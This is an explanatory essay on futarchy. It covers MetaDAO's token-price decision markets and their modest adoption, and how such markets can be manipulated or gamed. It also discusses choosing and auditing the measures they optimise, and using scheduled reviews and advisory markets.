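For about 25 years, almost nobody tried decision markets in a real organisation. Hanson then reported in *Futarchy Details* that two organisations had been using them for about a year. One was a foreign government's health organisation that he wasn't free to name, and the other was MetaDAO, which launched in November 2023. A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) runs many of its rules as software on a blockchain, and its members hold tokens that work somewhat like shares.

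MetaDAO uses the price of its own token as its measure. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* reduces the question for traders to "Will this decision make the token price go up or down?" Traders answer it in futarchy's usual two conditional markets, which MetaDAO calls "pass" and "fail". In an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, one side's average price has to lead the other's by 3 per cent.

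Traders have used the system to make important decisions about selling MetaDAO's tokens. Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government* reports that traders rejected an offer from the investment firm Pantera Capital to buy some. They have also approved sales to other investors, which raised more than $13 million in total, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. MetaDAO has removed its original cap of a million tokens, but can create new ones only through a proposal.

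Adoption has been modest. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* counted $50.5 million controlled by decision markets across 22 DAOs in October 2026, an average of about $2.3 million each. An earlier article, Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*, reported that a rival platform based on ordinary token voting was more popular, and that a MetaDAO founder had not foreseen how hard it would be for people to learn futarchy.

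These figures show that some people will trust a market with real money, but they provide little evidence about whether its decisions were good. Nobody can observe what MetaDAO's token would have been worth if traders had accepted Pantera's offer.

### Disputes over the token price

The choice between two similar prices can matter a great deal, even for an investment. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson imagines an organisation that has raised $100 and measures its success by total capital invested. An investor offers another $1 for 60 per cent of the ownership. If the organisation has 100 shares, it must create 150 more to give the investor that stake.

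| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital | $100 | $101 |
| Number of shares | 100 | 250 |
| Capital per share | $1.00 | $0.40 |

The offer raises total capital, so it would pass under this measure unless traders expect it to deter later investors. It would fail under a measure based on the value of each share. Hanson calls redistribution the hardest problem he knows of in futarchy and is not confident that even the best measure would prevent it.

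*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that the price per token isn't safe either. In one of its hypothetical examples, a consultant asks a DAO for $1 million for work it doesn't need. The token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed, and the proposal passes only if the "pass" price is 2 per cent above the "fail" price. The consultant keeps the "pass" price at $1.02 by buying from everyone who wants to sell, overpaying by 4 cents per token. If others sell 10 million tokens, the consultant loses $400,000 on them but receives $1 million from the DAO.

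The post also describes suppliers who threaten to damage the DAO if it rejects their overpriced contract. Once a supplier has made a credible threat, approving the contract is better for the token price, although a DAO that always refused such demands might never be threatened.

Its remedies include reviewers who keep abusive proposals away from the market. But these reviewers could then pass malicious proposals of their own and block any proposals meant to stop them, so members have to trust the reviewers.

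One commenter on the post considers the problem more theoretical than practical, arguing that a DAO that pays one such consultant will probably pay others, so traders should mark the token down by much more than the first payment. The commenter would expect to mark a token down by 5 to 10 per cent if a proposal cost the organisation 1 or 2 per cent. If the "pass" token in the example were worth $0.92 instead of $0.98, buying the same 10 million tokens would cost the consultant $1 million and wipe out the profit. The post's author answers that every proposal faces the same 2 per cent test, so passing one needn't make the next more likely to pass.

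The reply seems right about organisations whose members treat a bad decision as a sign that worse ones will follow. It gives less protection against many small payments that each look like an honest mistake.

### Who benefits from the wording

People who write a measure can favour themselves, often while sincerely believing it is the right one. A church that wants society to maximise the number of saved souls also gives itself the job of counting them. The charity's housing manager will probably suggest the number of people rehoused as the measure, because she sees every week how a dry flat helps a family. If the board accepts, her department will look more successful than the advice line and may get more of the budget.

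The charity could agree on a procedure for choosing goals instead of on the goals themselves. Somebody would still have to write the procedure and judge whether it works, but it should be easier to agree on, since neither the housing team nor the debt team knows which amendments it will want in ten years. The charity could also have people outside both teams draft the measure and require each drafter to state what they would gain from it.

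The people who calculate the measure also need watching. Hanson suggests having several agencies collect similar data and taking the median of their results. If two auditors reported that the charity had rehoused 95 and 100 people, and a third was bribed to report 180, the official figure would still be 100. This works less well if all three rely on the same spreadsheet from the director. Hanson points out that a great deal already depends on GDP, yet most rich countries seem to have kept corruption in its long-term measurement tolerable.

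Hanson's views on how much the utility function should include seem to be in tension. In the original proposal, Hanson sees no reason to leave out anything that contributes substantially to welfare, even if the best measures of it are noisy. For example, independent commissions could rank the beauty of city centres. But *What Is Liberal Futarchy?* raises the concern that a complicated measure leaves more room for corruption and gaming.

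Both can be right, because random errors and errors that someone can control have different effects. A commission that architects can flatter consistently favours one policy, while one that is equally likely to overrate or underrate a city centre only adds risk for traders. Leaving beauty out is also risky, because an optimiser may sacrifice whatever the measure omits. Before adding a term, the charity could ask who would gain from a false reading and whether they could produce one. By this test, wheezing diaries kept by parents are safer than diaries kept by the clinic that the charity is considering funding.

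### Scheduled reviews and advisory markets

An organisation can avoid much of this procedure by letting people keep the final decision and reviewing the measure on fixed dates. The charity might review its measure every three years and let every bonus and bet expire at the review, so that it never has to calculate an old measure. However, a bet made six months before a review could cover only six months of results, which is too short to show whether a dry flat has improved a child's health. The charity could let a few long-term bets run past the review, but it would then have to keep calculating the old measure until they expired.

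Between reviews, the organisation should monitor a measure that doesn't affect anyone's pay. Facebook found through surveys that many users thought their feeds had got worse while its official measure was doing well. A charity could phone 50 former clients each quarter and hold an early review if their answers got worse while the official score rose. Residents or auditors should also be able to call an early review, because a director who earns bonuses from the score has little reason to call one.

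An organisation can also start by using markets only for advice. Merkle suggests that an organisation that already surveys its members' satisfaction could open a market on future survey results and publish what traders expect from each proposal, without changing who decides. Members could then see how accurate the forecasts are before any decisions depend on them.

Hanson warns that such advice can mislead when the decision-makers know more than the traders. Suppose the charity's board will choose the new building only if it hears privately that the planners are going to approve it. Traders know this, so they forecast 100 families housed if the board chooses the building. The forecast is accurate, but a board that has heard nothing from the planners could mistake it for a reason to build, when the chance of approval is still one in two. Hanson suggests either letting insiders trade, so that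 prices reflect what they know, or letting the market make the decision. Either way, the charity would also have to set a clear and short period for deciding.

A measure is easiest to revise when no contract depends on it. Woodward-Clyde changed most of its metrics between 1972 and 1974 without having to keep using the old ones, because its directors used the utility function to guide their own judgement.
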